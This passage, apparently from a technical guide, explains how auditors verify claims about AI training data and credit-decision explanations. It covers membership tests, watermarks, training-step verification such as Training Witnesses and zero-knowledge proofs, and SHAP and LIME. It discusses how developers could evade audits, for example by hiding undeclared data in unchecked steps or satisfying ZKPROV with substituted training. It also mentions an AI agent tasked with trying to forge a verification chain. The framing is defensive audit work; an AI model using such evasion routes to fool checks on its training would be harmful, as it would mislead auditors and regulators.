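For bought data, the records usually end with a statement from the supplier. The lender can show what the bureau delivered, but the bureau collected the loan records from other banks and may promise in its contract only that it collected them lawfully. The auditor can ask for the bureau's own audit reports and check whether the contract gives the lender a right to inspect. The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines also call for auditors to check whether contracts with data suppliers cover retention and deletion. These terms matter when a borrower gets an error corrected at the bureau, because the old value may remain in the lender's training file.

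An auditor who can't trace the data further should state in the report where the evidence stops. For example, the auditor could write "We traced these loans to the bureau's delivery of 3 February and relied on the bureau's statement for their origin" instead of "We traced these loans to their origin," which would be inaccurate.

The paper trail is often shorter for models. Suppose the lender fine-tuned an open model from Hugging Face to read bank statements. The lender can document its own fine-tuning examples, but the original developer chose most of the training data. Jewitt and colleagues report in *Don't Trust the Label* that only 7.1% of Hugging Face models have their training datasets listed in the site's metadata tags.

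Even a full list of training datasets may leave licensing questions open. A popular model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts sentences into numbers so that software can compare their meanings, has a permissive licence and 21 declared training datasets. Jewitt and colleagues found that nine of the 21 had no declared licence and three required anyone who built on them to keep the same terms. They counted 1,656 applications on GitHub that used the model. The lender's auditor can report these problems but can't resolve them, because only the datasets' owners can grant the missing rights.

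### What the public can learn

Public disclosure rules now cover some of the models that lenders get from other developers. The two main rules are an EU rule for general-purpose AI models and a California law for generative AI, so neither covers the lender's tree-based credit model.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. An outsider should be able to learn the names of large public datasets, which crawlers (programs that collect web pages) the provider used and when, and whether it trained on its users' data. The provider must also list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content scraped, or a smaller share if it is a small company.

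The summary doesn't list individual works or give the exact mix of sources, and it reports the amount of data only in three broad ranges. Providers can describe licensed data briefly and don't have to name private datasets unless they are already publicly known. A company that modifies someone else's model only has to describe the data it added and name the original model. An author could learn that a provider scraped the site that hosts her book, but not whether the provider trained the model on the book. The AI Office, which enforces the rule, doesn't check individual works either.

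California's AB 2013 requires a similar overview from developers of generative AI. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), developers must describe their data sources, how they cleaned the data and whether they bought or licensed it. They must also disclose whether it includes personal information, copyrighted material or synthetic (software-generated) data.

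Researchers have had trouble even finding the EU summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) found five by 12 January. By August, when enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, had found 39. The group reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most providers named Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, without giving the version. Since each version holds different pages, readers could not tell which pages a model was trained on. No provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template calls for domains.

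The count has since reached 80. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades 64 of them and lists 46 more models that appear to need a summary but for which the group couldn't find one. Only 11 of the 64 scored B+ or better for usefulness, and most of those came from small or publicly funded developers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Some of the missing summaries may not be due yet, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives providers until August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

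These grades measure what a company discloses, not whether the disclosures are accurate. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the same limit. It scores developers, for example, on whether they disclose the size and composition of their data. Shen and colleagues argue that outsiders can hardly check such disclosures. Someone who can only query a model can't tell whether people consented to the use of their data or what the workers who labelled it earned. Even when a developer lists its datasets, showing that the list is complete is much harder than testing whether a listed dataset was used.

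Unlike the public, the AI Office can demand information from a provider and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Shen and colleagues expect some false disclosures to be exposed only by people who already know the facts, such as data workers and vendors.

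## Technical tests of claims about training data

The lender's records list the 189,100 loans in its training file. An auditor who wants more than records can test three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the developer used particular data, that it used nothing else, and that the data affected a particular decision.

### Did the developer use this data?

A membership test is for people who have only the model, since an auditor who has the training file can search it for a record. For example, the credit bureau might use one if it suspects that the vendor trained the lender's language model on the bureau's written credit reports without permission, and the vendor won't disclose its data.

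The usual test starts from the model's loss on a text, which measures how badly the model predicts it. For a text of *T* tokens:

loss = −(1/*T*) × the sum of log *p*(token, given the tokens before it)

Training lowers a model's loss on its training texts, so one test for whether a text was in the training data checks whether the model's loss on it falls below a threshold. To compute the loss, an auditor needs the probability the model gives to each token, but a vendor may reveal only the text the model generates.

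Tests of whether a text was in a large language model's training data give only weak evidence. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 of these membership tests on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. The study matched the used and unused texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date, so that a test couldn't succeed by detecting those differences instead. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best tests averaged 0.68. One of them, among the simplest in the study, compares the model's loss on a text with the text's compressed size. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other material. Detection improved as the models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, but not at 32 billion.

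Fine-tuning seems to leave clearer traces. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a test that looks at the tokens a model gets wrong, because the model often gives the right token a raised probability there if it has seen the text before. On a fine-tuned GPT-2, a small and old model, the test found 66.3% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. With false alarms limited to 0.1%, it found only 14.0%. The bureau would therefore have a better chance of detecting the use of its reports if someone had used them for fine-tuning than if they were a tiny part of the vendor's original training data.

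### Why a high score proves little

Suppose the model's loss on the bureau's reports is lower than on 99% of other texts. To judge how strongly this suggests that the model was trained on the reports, the bureau needs the test's false-positive rate, which is how often a model that never saw them would give the same result. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can put a limit on this rate for a large commercial model. The direct method would be to train many comparable models without the reports and run the test on each, but an outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the training.

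Running the test on other texts takes less computation, but it doesn't show how models that weren't trained on the text in question would perform on it. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case. Suppose models not trained on a certain report have a loss of 0 on it half the time, due to chance in training, and a loss of 1 on every other unused text. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 never flags those other texts, so its false-positive rate appears to be zero, even though the rate for the report is 50%.

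Good comparison texts are also hard to find. The vendor can't have trained the model on reports that the bureau wrote after training ended, but those reports mention newer events and products, and the model may predict them badly for that reason alone. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching their used and unused texts, the scores of some tests changed by as much as 0.42.

Using unpublished drafts for comparison avoids the problem with dates, but a final version usually differs from its drafts in quality. Publication also affects what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model that was not trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries about them.

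Near-duplicates cause the most serious errors. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 128 copies of an open language model on news articles, randomly choosing which target articles each copy was trained on. They set the test to give 1% false positives when the training data contained nothing similar to the target article. When a copy was trained on a near-duplicate, such as another newspaper's version of the same agency story, but not on the article itself, the test wrongly flagged the article as training data 99.7% of the time.

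The overall false-positive rate depends on how common near-duplicates are. If one in ten of the bureau's unused reports had a near-duplicate in the training data, and the test had the same false-positive rates as on the news articles, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 11%. Credit reports follow templates, so the share with near-duplicates might be much higher.

Removing the closest duplicates before training did not solve the problem. With the test set to a 5% false positive rate, Liu and colleagues still found rates of about 92% and 99% for articles whose less similar versions had stayed in the training data. Paraphrases with different wording raised the rate only to 10%, so the test mostly detected shared wording. An auditor who can't rule out near-duplicates should report that the model trained on this text or something very like it. The same experiments support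 this weaker claim, since they could detect exposure to a family of similar articles almost perfectly.

The accused company can exploit the difference between the two claims. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a dispute in which the company runs the auditor's test on similar records that it never trained on, and shows the judge that the test flags those too.

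### When the data owner made a random choice

The bureau can get a known false-positive rate if it plans ahead. For example, it could prepare 100 versions of a report that differ only in a meaningless reference code and publish only one, chosen at random. Later, it would compute the model's loss on all 100 and rank them.

If the vendor never used the report, the model's ranking can't depend on which version the bureau drew for publication, so the published version has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. In general, with *N* versions and a rule that accepts any of the top *k* places, the false-positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. If the bureau did the same with three reports, using a separate draw for each, and the vendor used none of them, all three published versions would come first one time in a million.

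The calculation needs no comparison models because the randomness comes from the bureau's draw, not the training. It fails if the bureau picked the code by hand, or if other people copied it into pages that the vendor did use. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding the code where only web crawlers will read it. The bureau should also deposit a record of the 100 versions and the draw with an outside party, since a sceptical judge may ask whether it decided which version to call published after seeing the ranking.

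The 1 in 100 is the chance that the published version would rank first if the vendor had never used the report, not the probability that the vendor is innocent. If the bureau tested 200 vendors that had never used its reports, it should expect the published version to rank first for about two of them. A poor ranking doesn't clear a vendor, because the model may have learned from the report without memorising the code.

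Some datasets already contain suitable codes, because people publish random strings such as file hashes, shortened links and cryptocurrency addresses for other reasons. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) generated 127 new strings in the same format for each real one and checked whether the model ranked the real ones unusually high. With 100 real strings per dataset, the test identified every training dataset they tried, on three Pythia models and one OLMo model. It raised no false alarms in seven checks on data not used for training.

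Seven checks is a small number, and the method is easy to get wrong. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately generated strings that didn't match the real format, data that had not been used in training began to look as if it had. But the bureau could run this test on an existing model if its reports already carry random reference numbers.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. The first is a watermark, which the data owner adds before publication by using a secret random key to favour certain words. The owner then looks for the same preference in the model's output, and detection can work even when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. The second is getting the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. A reproduced passage doesn't show where the developer got the text, because other websites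 may have copied it.

Owners of large collections often want a list of the documents that a developer used in training, and a long list will contain mistakes. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to limit the expected share of wrong entries. If the limit is 5% and the list names 200 documents, about ten may be wrong. The reliability of the limit depends on how well the auditor knows how unused documents score.

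### Did the developer use anything else?

Membership tests cannot show that a developer used only the data it declared, because nobody can test every text that exists. To verify that claim, an auditor has to check the training process.

Full retraining is the most direct method. The auditor runs the declared code on the declared file and compares the result with the model in use. Training a few hundred trees on 189,100 loans should take minutes. If the lender kept the random seed and the software version, the new model file should have the same hash as the old one.

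An auditor can test whether the declared file and code are enough to produce a model by rerunning the training and checking that the result matches exactly. Even if it does, undeclared data may have been used. For example, the code for a lending model might load a second table of loans, or the training might have started from an existing model that was built with other data, so the auditor also has to read the code. A mismatch is harder to interpret because a software update could cause it.

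Retraining a large language model costs about as much as training it the first time, so researchers have looked for ways to check only part of the work. Each training step uses a batch of data to adjust the model's parameters slightly. If the developer saves enough information, an auditor can replay a few steps and check whether the declared data produces the recorded result.

Suppose the auditor replays each step with probability 1%, and a replay always exposes a false step. The chance that all *k* false steps escape is 0.99^*k*, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^*k*:

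| False steps | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 459 | 99% |

Spot replay is good at finding large amounts of undeclared data but poor at finding small amounts. In a run of 100,000 steps, an auditor who replays a random 1% would very probably detect undeclared data used in 300 steps, which is only 0.3% of the run. But if each step uses 500 documents, a developer could hide 5,000 documents in ten steps with only about a 10% chance of being caught. Replaying 10% of the steps would raise that chance to 65%, but would take ten times as much computation.

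### Training Witnesses

Earlier replay schemes required developers to save full copies of the model again and again, which is slow and takes a lot of storage. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, a paper from September, record a small fingerprint of the model at every step instead. A checking program runs alongside the training software and produces a signed chain of entries:

1. Before a step, the program records fingerprints of the parameters, the batch of data and the optimiser state (the extra numbers that training carries from one step to the next).
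2. The developer's software computes the step, and the program records fingerprints of the new parameters and optimiser state.
3. The program derives a random number from these records, which decides whether to replay the step. In the experiments it replayed 1% of them.
4. The program signs the entry and adds it to a hash chain.

The developer must commit to each step before learning whether the program will replay it, so it can't cheat only on the steps that go unchecked. Afterwards, a verifier confirms that each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, and that the finished model matches a fingerprint in the chain.

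The program computes the parameter fingerprint, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch, at every step, so the calculation must take little compute. It multiplies each matrix of parameters, *θ*, by a fixed matrix *Q* with far fewer columns, and hashes the product *θQ*. If *Q* has *l* columns, a change to one row of *θ* can leave the product the same only if it alters at least *l* + 1 numbers in that row. A developer who tampers with the parameters must therefore either change the sketch or alter many numbers, which creates more chances to detect the tampering in a replay.

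The chain can also show whether the developer trained on a particular text. For each batch, it holds a hash of every run of consecutive tokens of a fixed length. The bureau could hash the passages of a credit report in the same way and search the chain for those hashes. A match means that the developer trained on those words. If nothing matches and the chain is sound, the developer did not train on them, a conclusion no membership test can support. The search might still miss a lightly edited copy, because changing one token changes the hash of every run that contains it.

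Liu and Sharma tried the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. When they added, removed or swapped training sequences, the detection rates closely matched their calculations. An older statistical method, which relies on a model's brief tendency to overfit data it has just seen, could not reliably detect additions. Recording the chain increased the 2-billion-parameter model's training time by at most 19% and its memory use by at most 11%. That test split the model between two processors, and the program did much of its copying while they exchanged data. Training on a single busy processor leaves less idle time for copying.

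The system depends on several assumptions, including that the developer can't alter the checking program or imitate its signatures. The verifier has to take this on trust because the program runs on the developer's own computer. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to make tampering and imitation difficult, and describe part of the protection as "best-effort". They did not commission a professional security audit, but they had an AI agent spend eight hours trying to forge a chain, and it failed. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could remove the need to trust the developer on this, but would be slower.

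The verifier also needs the initial parameters, because a developer could first train a model on secret data and then start an honest chain from it. The verifier must register each attempt and treat abandoned ones as failures, or the developer could repeat the run until the random checks happened to miss everything.

The guarantee that Liu and Sharma prove is also weaker than the figures in the table. A replay compares only the sketch, the optimiser state and one randomly chosen parameter. In the worst case, a developer finds a change that affects neither the sketch nor the optimiser state, so only the random parameter can expose it. If the change touched one parameter in a thousand, each false step would have a 1% × 0.1% chance of discovery, and the chance of discovering at least one of 300 such steps would be about 0.3%. Such a change would be hard to find and even harder to make useful.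 Liu and Sharma searched for one on a 100-million-parameter model, and the sketch caught every attempt they report. An auditor can reasonably use 95% as the expected detection rate for 300 ordinary false steps, but it is not a proven minimum.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is meant to let a developer prove how it trained a model without showing anyone the data or parameters. Balan and colleagues explain that such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The developer first publishes commitments, which are sealed values that hide the data and the model but prevent the developer from swapping either one later. It then proves that the declared calculation turns the committed data into the committed model.

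The proof takes a long time to compute because the developer has to translate every multiplication in training into equations and prove that the equations hold. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model, a model with 2 billion parameters would need about 200 seconds per step, or 231 days for 100,000 steps.

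Fine-tuning is easier to prove, since it can leave most parameters unchanged. Akgül and colleagues report that proving each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds with a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take about two to four days, although checking the finished proof takes less than a fifth of a second. The method replaces some of the model's arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove, which made the model's predictions slightly worse. I'd want someone else to reproduce these timings, because the paper also contains long passages about unrelated research on Wi-Fi sensing.

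Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, avoid most of the cost by not proving the training steps at all. In their main example, a hospital signs a description of an approved dataset, and a company fine-tunes a language model on it. The company calculates how much each parameter changed, Δ*W*, and combines the changes with a list of numbers, *v*, that it derives using the signed description:

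*B* = Δ*W*₁*v*₁ + Δ*W*₂*v*₂ + …

It then proves that the signature is genuine, that Δ*W* is the difference between the new and old models, and that it calculated *B* correctly.

None of this involves the training. A company with a genuine signature could fine-tune on other data, compute Δ*W* from the resulting model and satisfy the same equations. The formal security proof covers forged signatures, false arithmetic and proofs reused for another answer, but not this substitution. ZKPROV therefore shows that a company has linked its model to an approved dataset, but not that it trained the model on that dataset, let alone only on that dataset. Its speed is also unclear. One table gives about 1.5 seconds to produce a proof for a 32-layer model, while a comparison with other systems gives 122 seconds.

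Training Witnesses describes a way to check training steps, but it requires trust in a program on the developer's computer. A zero-knowledge proof of every step doesn't require that trust, but it is still too slow for large models. The lender needs neither method for its credit model, because the auditor can retrain that model. The methods would be more useful for the vendor's language model if the vendor had recorded a chain or prepared for a proof before training began.

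### Did the data shape this decision?

The auditor still has to find out whether the 2,100 wrongly included loans affected the decision to refuse the applicant. The direct test is to retrain the model without those loans. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining, even when they remove a whole group.

Suppose the auditor trains 20 models with these loans and 20 without, using a different seed each time to allow for randomness:

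| Training data | Average score for the applicant | Standard deviation | Models that approve (cut-off 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the 2,100 loans | 584 | 4 | 0 of 20 |
| Without them | 606 | 4 | 19 of 20 |

The difference is 22 points, with a standard error of √(4²/20 + 4²/20), or about 1.3, so chance can't plausibly explain it. The auditor can report that the loans lowered this applicant's score and that a model trained without them would probably have approved the application. To find out what a correct training file would have done, the auditor would also have to restore the 400 missing bureau loans.

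The same test is impractical for detecting the effect of one loan among 189,100. If a single loan moved the score by 0.1 points, the auditor would need a standard error of about 0.05 to detect it, which would require training 12,800 models with the loan and 12,800 without. Fixing the random seed is only a limited help, because removing a row can change which rows the software samples for every later tree.

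Leave-one-out results can also mislead when records resemble each other. Liu and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without particular images, and scored how well a test could detect the difference, from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). For the images easiest to detect, adding eight near-copies to the training data reduced the score from 0.55 to 0.11, because the model learned almost the same thing from the copies. In language models, however, the exact passage still left its own detectable trace.

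For the lender, two almost identical loans could each appear to have no effect when removed alone, even though together they changed the decision. The auditor should therefore remove groups of similar loans before concluding that none of them mattered.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training examples affected an output, usually without training a new model for each example. The classic method is the influence function. It applies to models whose parameters, *θ*, minimise the average loss over *n* training examples. If *f* is the output of interest and *L* is the loss on training example *z*, then:

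change in *f* from removing *z* ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) shows how the loss on *z* changes as the parameters move, and therefore the direction in which *z* pulled them during training. The Hessian *H* measures how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values, so *H*⁻¹ converts the pull into a distance. The last gradient, ∇*f*, converts this movement into a change in the output.

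Suppose a model with one parameter predicts the average of 100 numbers, and its loss on each number is half the squared error. The average is 50, and one of the numbers is 149. Here *H* is 1 and ∇*L*(*z*) is 50 − 149 = −99, so the formula gives an estimate of −0.99 for the change in the average when 149 is removed, close to the true change of −1.

Neural networks fit the assumptions much less well. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and there may be many minima. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion rows and columns, so every practical method approximates it. The formula doesn't apply directly to the lender's trees, because their if-then splits don't change smoothly, but retraining them takes so little computation that the auditor hardly needs an estimate.

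Researchers test an attribution method by comparing its predictions with the results of actual retraining. They might draw 100 random halves of the training data, train a model on each, and record each model's output for one test case. The method then predicts those 100 outputs from its influence scores alone. A correlation near 1 between the predicted and actual outputs means the scores predict the effect of removing data. A correlation near 0 means they are useless for that purpose, even if the top-ranked examples look plausible.

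By this measure, many methods have done badly on large models. Ilyas and Engstrom write in *MAGIC* (2025) that existing methods' estimates often correlate only weakly with the results of retraining. Their method came close to the best achievable accuracy by working backwards through the whole training run, including the order in which the model saw the data. An auditor would need the training data, the code and a great deal of computing time to do the same.

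An auditor who receives a list of "most influential" loans or documents should ask for evidence that the list has been tested on the model in question. If it hasn't, a reasonable minimum test is to retrain the model without the top 1,000 examples, retrain it separately without 1,000 random ones, and compare the results.

### Why a matching text is not a cause

Searching the training data for text from a model's output takes relatively little computation. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the user the documents that contain them. It searches trillions of tokens in seconds by using an index prepared in advance. It works for models such as OLMo, whose developer can open the full training data to a search.

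A match is excellent evidence that the text was in the training data but poor evidence that the document caused the answer, and the tool's makers warn users not to infer causation from it. Suppose the lender's language model drafts a refusal letter containing the phrase "insufficient income for the amount of credit requested", and the search finds the same words in a bank's template from 2019. Thousands of other documents may contain them too, and removing the template might not change the letter. The phrase is so ordinary that the model could have produced it even if no training document had contained it.

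A search can also miss the documents that mattered most. The model may have learned to treat irregular income as a bad sign from thousands of discussions of self-employment that share no phrase with the letter. Searching for past borrowers who resemble the refused applicant has the same problem. A close resemblance is a good reason to retrain the model without that borrower's loan, but it doesn't show that the loan lowered the score. Until someone has retrained the model without the 2019 template, the auditor should write that the phrase "also appears in" the template, not that it "comes from" it.

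## How feature attributions are computed and what they leave open

Suppose a lender refuses an application and writes to the applicant that missed payments were the main reason, which the lender took from a feature attribution. Whether that reason is right depends on both the model and the choices made in computing the attribution, which the lender doesn't mention in the letter.

### LIME

LIME comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It imitates a complicated model near one applicant with a formula simple enough to read:

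1. The software creates many variations on the applicant's data, for example with a higher income or one missed payment instead of two.
2. It runs the lender's model on each variation and records the score.
3. It gives each variation a weight, which is larger the more the variation resembles the applicant.
4. It fits a linear formula to the scores, so that variations with large weights count most.

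The formula's coefficients then serve as the attribution scores, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes. A coefficient of −18 for missed payments means that, near this applicant, each extra missed payment lowers the score by about 18 points. In symbols, LIME looks for the formula *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the lender's model, *π* is the set of weights, *L* is the weighted squared error between the formula and the model, and Ω is a penalty for complicated formulas.

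Someone has to choose how far LIME's variations can differ from the applicant's actual data. Suppose a model takes off 20 points for any income below €30,000 and otherwise ignores income. For an applicant who earns €24,000, variations between €22,000 and €26,000 all lose the same 20 points, so LIME gives income a coefficient of zero. If the variations go up to €40,000, income gets a positive coefficient. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, point out that LIME's usual weights are chosen by rule of thumb, and that the formula may not reproduce the model's score even for the applicant whose score it is meant to explain.

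### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, takes the difference between the applicant's score and an average score and divides it among the inputs. It uses Shapley values, a method from 1950s game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. The calculation can be pictured as revealing the applicant's inputs one at a time. Each step computes the expected score given the inputs revealed so far and credits any change in it to the newest input. The credit can depend on the order, so SHAP averages it over every possible order.

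For *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. *v*(*S*) is the expected score when only the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The shares always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, so if the applicant scored 583 and the average is 640, they add up to −57.

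A model with 20 inputs has 2²⁰ such sets, or just over a million. General-purpose software therefore estimates the shares from a sample of these sets, although a faster algorithm for tree-based models can compute the shares exactly.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have three properties at once: the shares add up to the score, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof applies only once somebody has defined *v*(*S*), so it doesn't make SHAP the one right answer. Most models can't score an applicant whose income is missing, so the software has to fill in a value, which it can do in more than one way.

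### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "You would have been approved with one missed payment instead of two." The software tries altered versions of the applicant's data and keeps those that the model approves. Ideally it reports the smallest change, but that requires a rule for comparing different kinds of change, such as €4,000 more income and one fewer missed payment.

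A decision usually has many counterfactuals, which are sets of input changes that would reverse it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found more than 100 for each person in a well-known credit dataset with 20 inputs. Sometimes no counterfactual changes only a few inputs. On a medical dataset, they found many ways to reverse a linear model's prediction by changing a single input, but none for a tree-based model that was about as accurate.

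### Did postcode matter?

A much smaller model shows how the choice of filling method can change a SHAP result. It computes a risk score, where higher is worse, from two inputs. Input *x*₁ is 1 if the applicant has a low income and 0 otherwise, and *x*₂ is 1 if they live in a certain group of postcodes and 0 otherwise. The score is 10 × *x*₁. Half of all applicants have a low income, and they are the same half who live in those postcodes, so the two inputs always match.

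An applicant with a 1 for both income and postcode scores 10, while the average score is 5. SHAP has to divide the extra 5 points between the two inputs.

With independent filling, the software draws a missing value from all applicants and ignores what it already knows about this one. With conditional filling, it draws only from applicants who match the known values. The expected scores differ in one place:

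| Inputs the software knows | Expected score, independent filling | Expected score, conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
| Income only | 10 | 10 |
| Postcode only | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

If the software is given only the applicant's postcode, independent filling treats their income as equally likely to be high or low, while conditional filling infers a low income because everyone else in that postcode has one.

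There are two possible orders, so each counts for half. In each line below, the named input comes first in the first bracket and last in the second:

- Independent filling, income: ½ × (10 − 5) + ½ × (10 − 5) = 5
- Independent filling, postcode: ½ × (5 − 5) + ½ × (10 − 10) = 0
- Conditional filling, income: ½ × (10 − 5) + ½ × (10 − 10) = 2.5
- Conditional filling, postcode: ½ × (10 − 5) + ½ × (10 − 10) = 2.5

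Both sums are correct, but they measure different things. Independent filling tests whether the score would change if someone typed a different postcode into the model, and it wouldn't. Knowing the postcode does help to predict the score, in this case perfectly, and that is what conditional filling measures. "Did postcode matter?" could mean either, so the auditor has to specify which before the question can be answered.

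It could also mean "Would this person have scored better if they had lived somewhere else?" The answer depends on whether living in those postcodes lowers people's incomes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version of SHAP that counts such indirect effects, but someone has to tell the software which inputs affect which.

Researchers disagree about which filling is right. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum use essentially the same example to argue for independent filling, on the grounds that an explanation shouldn't credit an input the model ignores. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling but offered independent filling as an easier-to-compute approximation. An auditor who reads "we use SHAP" in the lender's documents therefore can't tell which question the lender answered.

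Independent filling has a cost, which is that it runs the model on people who don't exist, such as a low earner outside those postcodes. Consider three models:

| Model | Independent filling: income, postcode | Conditional filling: income, postcode |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × *x*₁ | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| 10 × *x*₂ | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| 5 × *x*₁ + 5 × *x*₂ | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

All three models agree on the score of each real applicant. Attributions computed with conditional filling are therefore the same for all three. Those computed with independent filling can differ, but only because the models would score imaginary applicants differently.

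Independent filling is the better match for the lender's third criterion, whether a stated reason lowered the score, because the auditor's test also changes one input and leaves the rest alone. A postcode share of zero should not reassure an auditor about discrimination, since everyone in those postcodes gets the worse score. To check for that, the auditor should compare scores between postcodes, which doesn't require attribution.

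The average used for comparison affects the attributions as much as the values used to fill in missing inputs. If the lender compared the applicant only with other people on low incomes, the average would be 10 and both shares would be zero. In an invented example with two population groups, Bordt and colleagues moved almost all the credit from one input to the other by comparing a person with everyone instead of with that person's own group.

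### What theory says about attributions

An input can be important and still get a SHAP share of zero, even in a model with only one input. Suppose a model gives 640 points for no missed payments, 600 for one and 560 for two, and that the three cases are equally common. An applicant with one missed payment scores exactly the average, so SHAP gives missed payments a share of zero, even though one fewer would have added 40 points.

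Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved much more general results in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024). They showed that if a model is flexible enough, methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how it behaves. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues address the related question of what a reader can learn from an explanation but not from the score alone.

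One way to test whether an explanation is informative is to consider every model the lender might be using that would give this applicant this score. The explanation rules out some of these models. It is informative only if the remaining models can't produce some pattern of scores for other people that was possible before. By this test, SHAP with independent filling is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The shares depend only on the average score and on the scores of people who have at least one value exactly in common with the applicant. A deep enough tree can keep those fixed and still give any scores to any finite group of people who have no value in common with the applicant. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the proof holds for any finite number of them.

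Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. Even if the lender says that an income of €28,000 would have led to approval, the model could still refuse someone with €28,100. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest is more useful, because it rules out approval for any smaller change. Günther and colleagues note that practical software searches for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

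SHAP becomes informative if the reader knows that the tree's depth is limited. This helps little with this lender's model, because a sum of 300 trees, each six questions deep, can behave like a single tree up to 1,800 questions deep.

These are worst-case results and don't prove that the lender's letters are wrong. The theorem on trees assumes continuous inputs, where two people almost never share an exact value, but thousands of applicants have exactly two missed payments. The theorem also concerns what a reader can rule out with certainty. An applicant who has only the letter is in roughly that reader's position, but an auditor who can run the model is not.

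### Credit for inputs unrelated to the outcome

Attributions can mislead even when they describe the model correctly. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) shows that popular methods assign importance to inputs that have no statistical link to the outcome the model predicts. This happens when the model uses one input to correct another. In the paper's medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so the model needs the patient's age to determine whether a reading is unusual.

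A loan model could do the same. Suppose that repayment depends only on how much spare money people have, but the lender sees only their bank balance after they have paid a tax bill. The model adds the tax bill back to the balance to recover the spare money:

| | Spare money | Tax bill | Bank balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | €700 | €300 | €400 |
| Refused applicant | €500 | €100 | €400 |

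The refused applicant's result is 500 instead of 700. Their balance is exactly average, so SHAP with independent filling attributes none of the shortfall to the balance and all of it to the tax bill. A letter based on this would give the reason for refusal as a tax bill that was too small. But if the bill had been €200 larger, the balance would have been €200 smaller and the result would not have changed.

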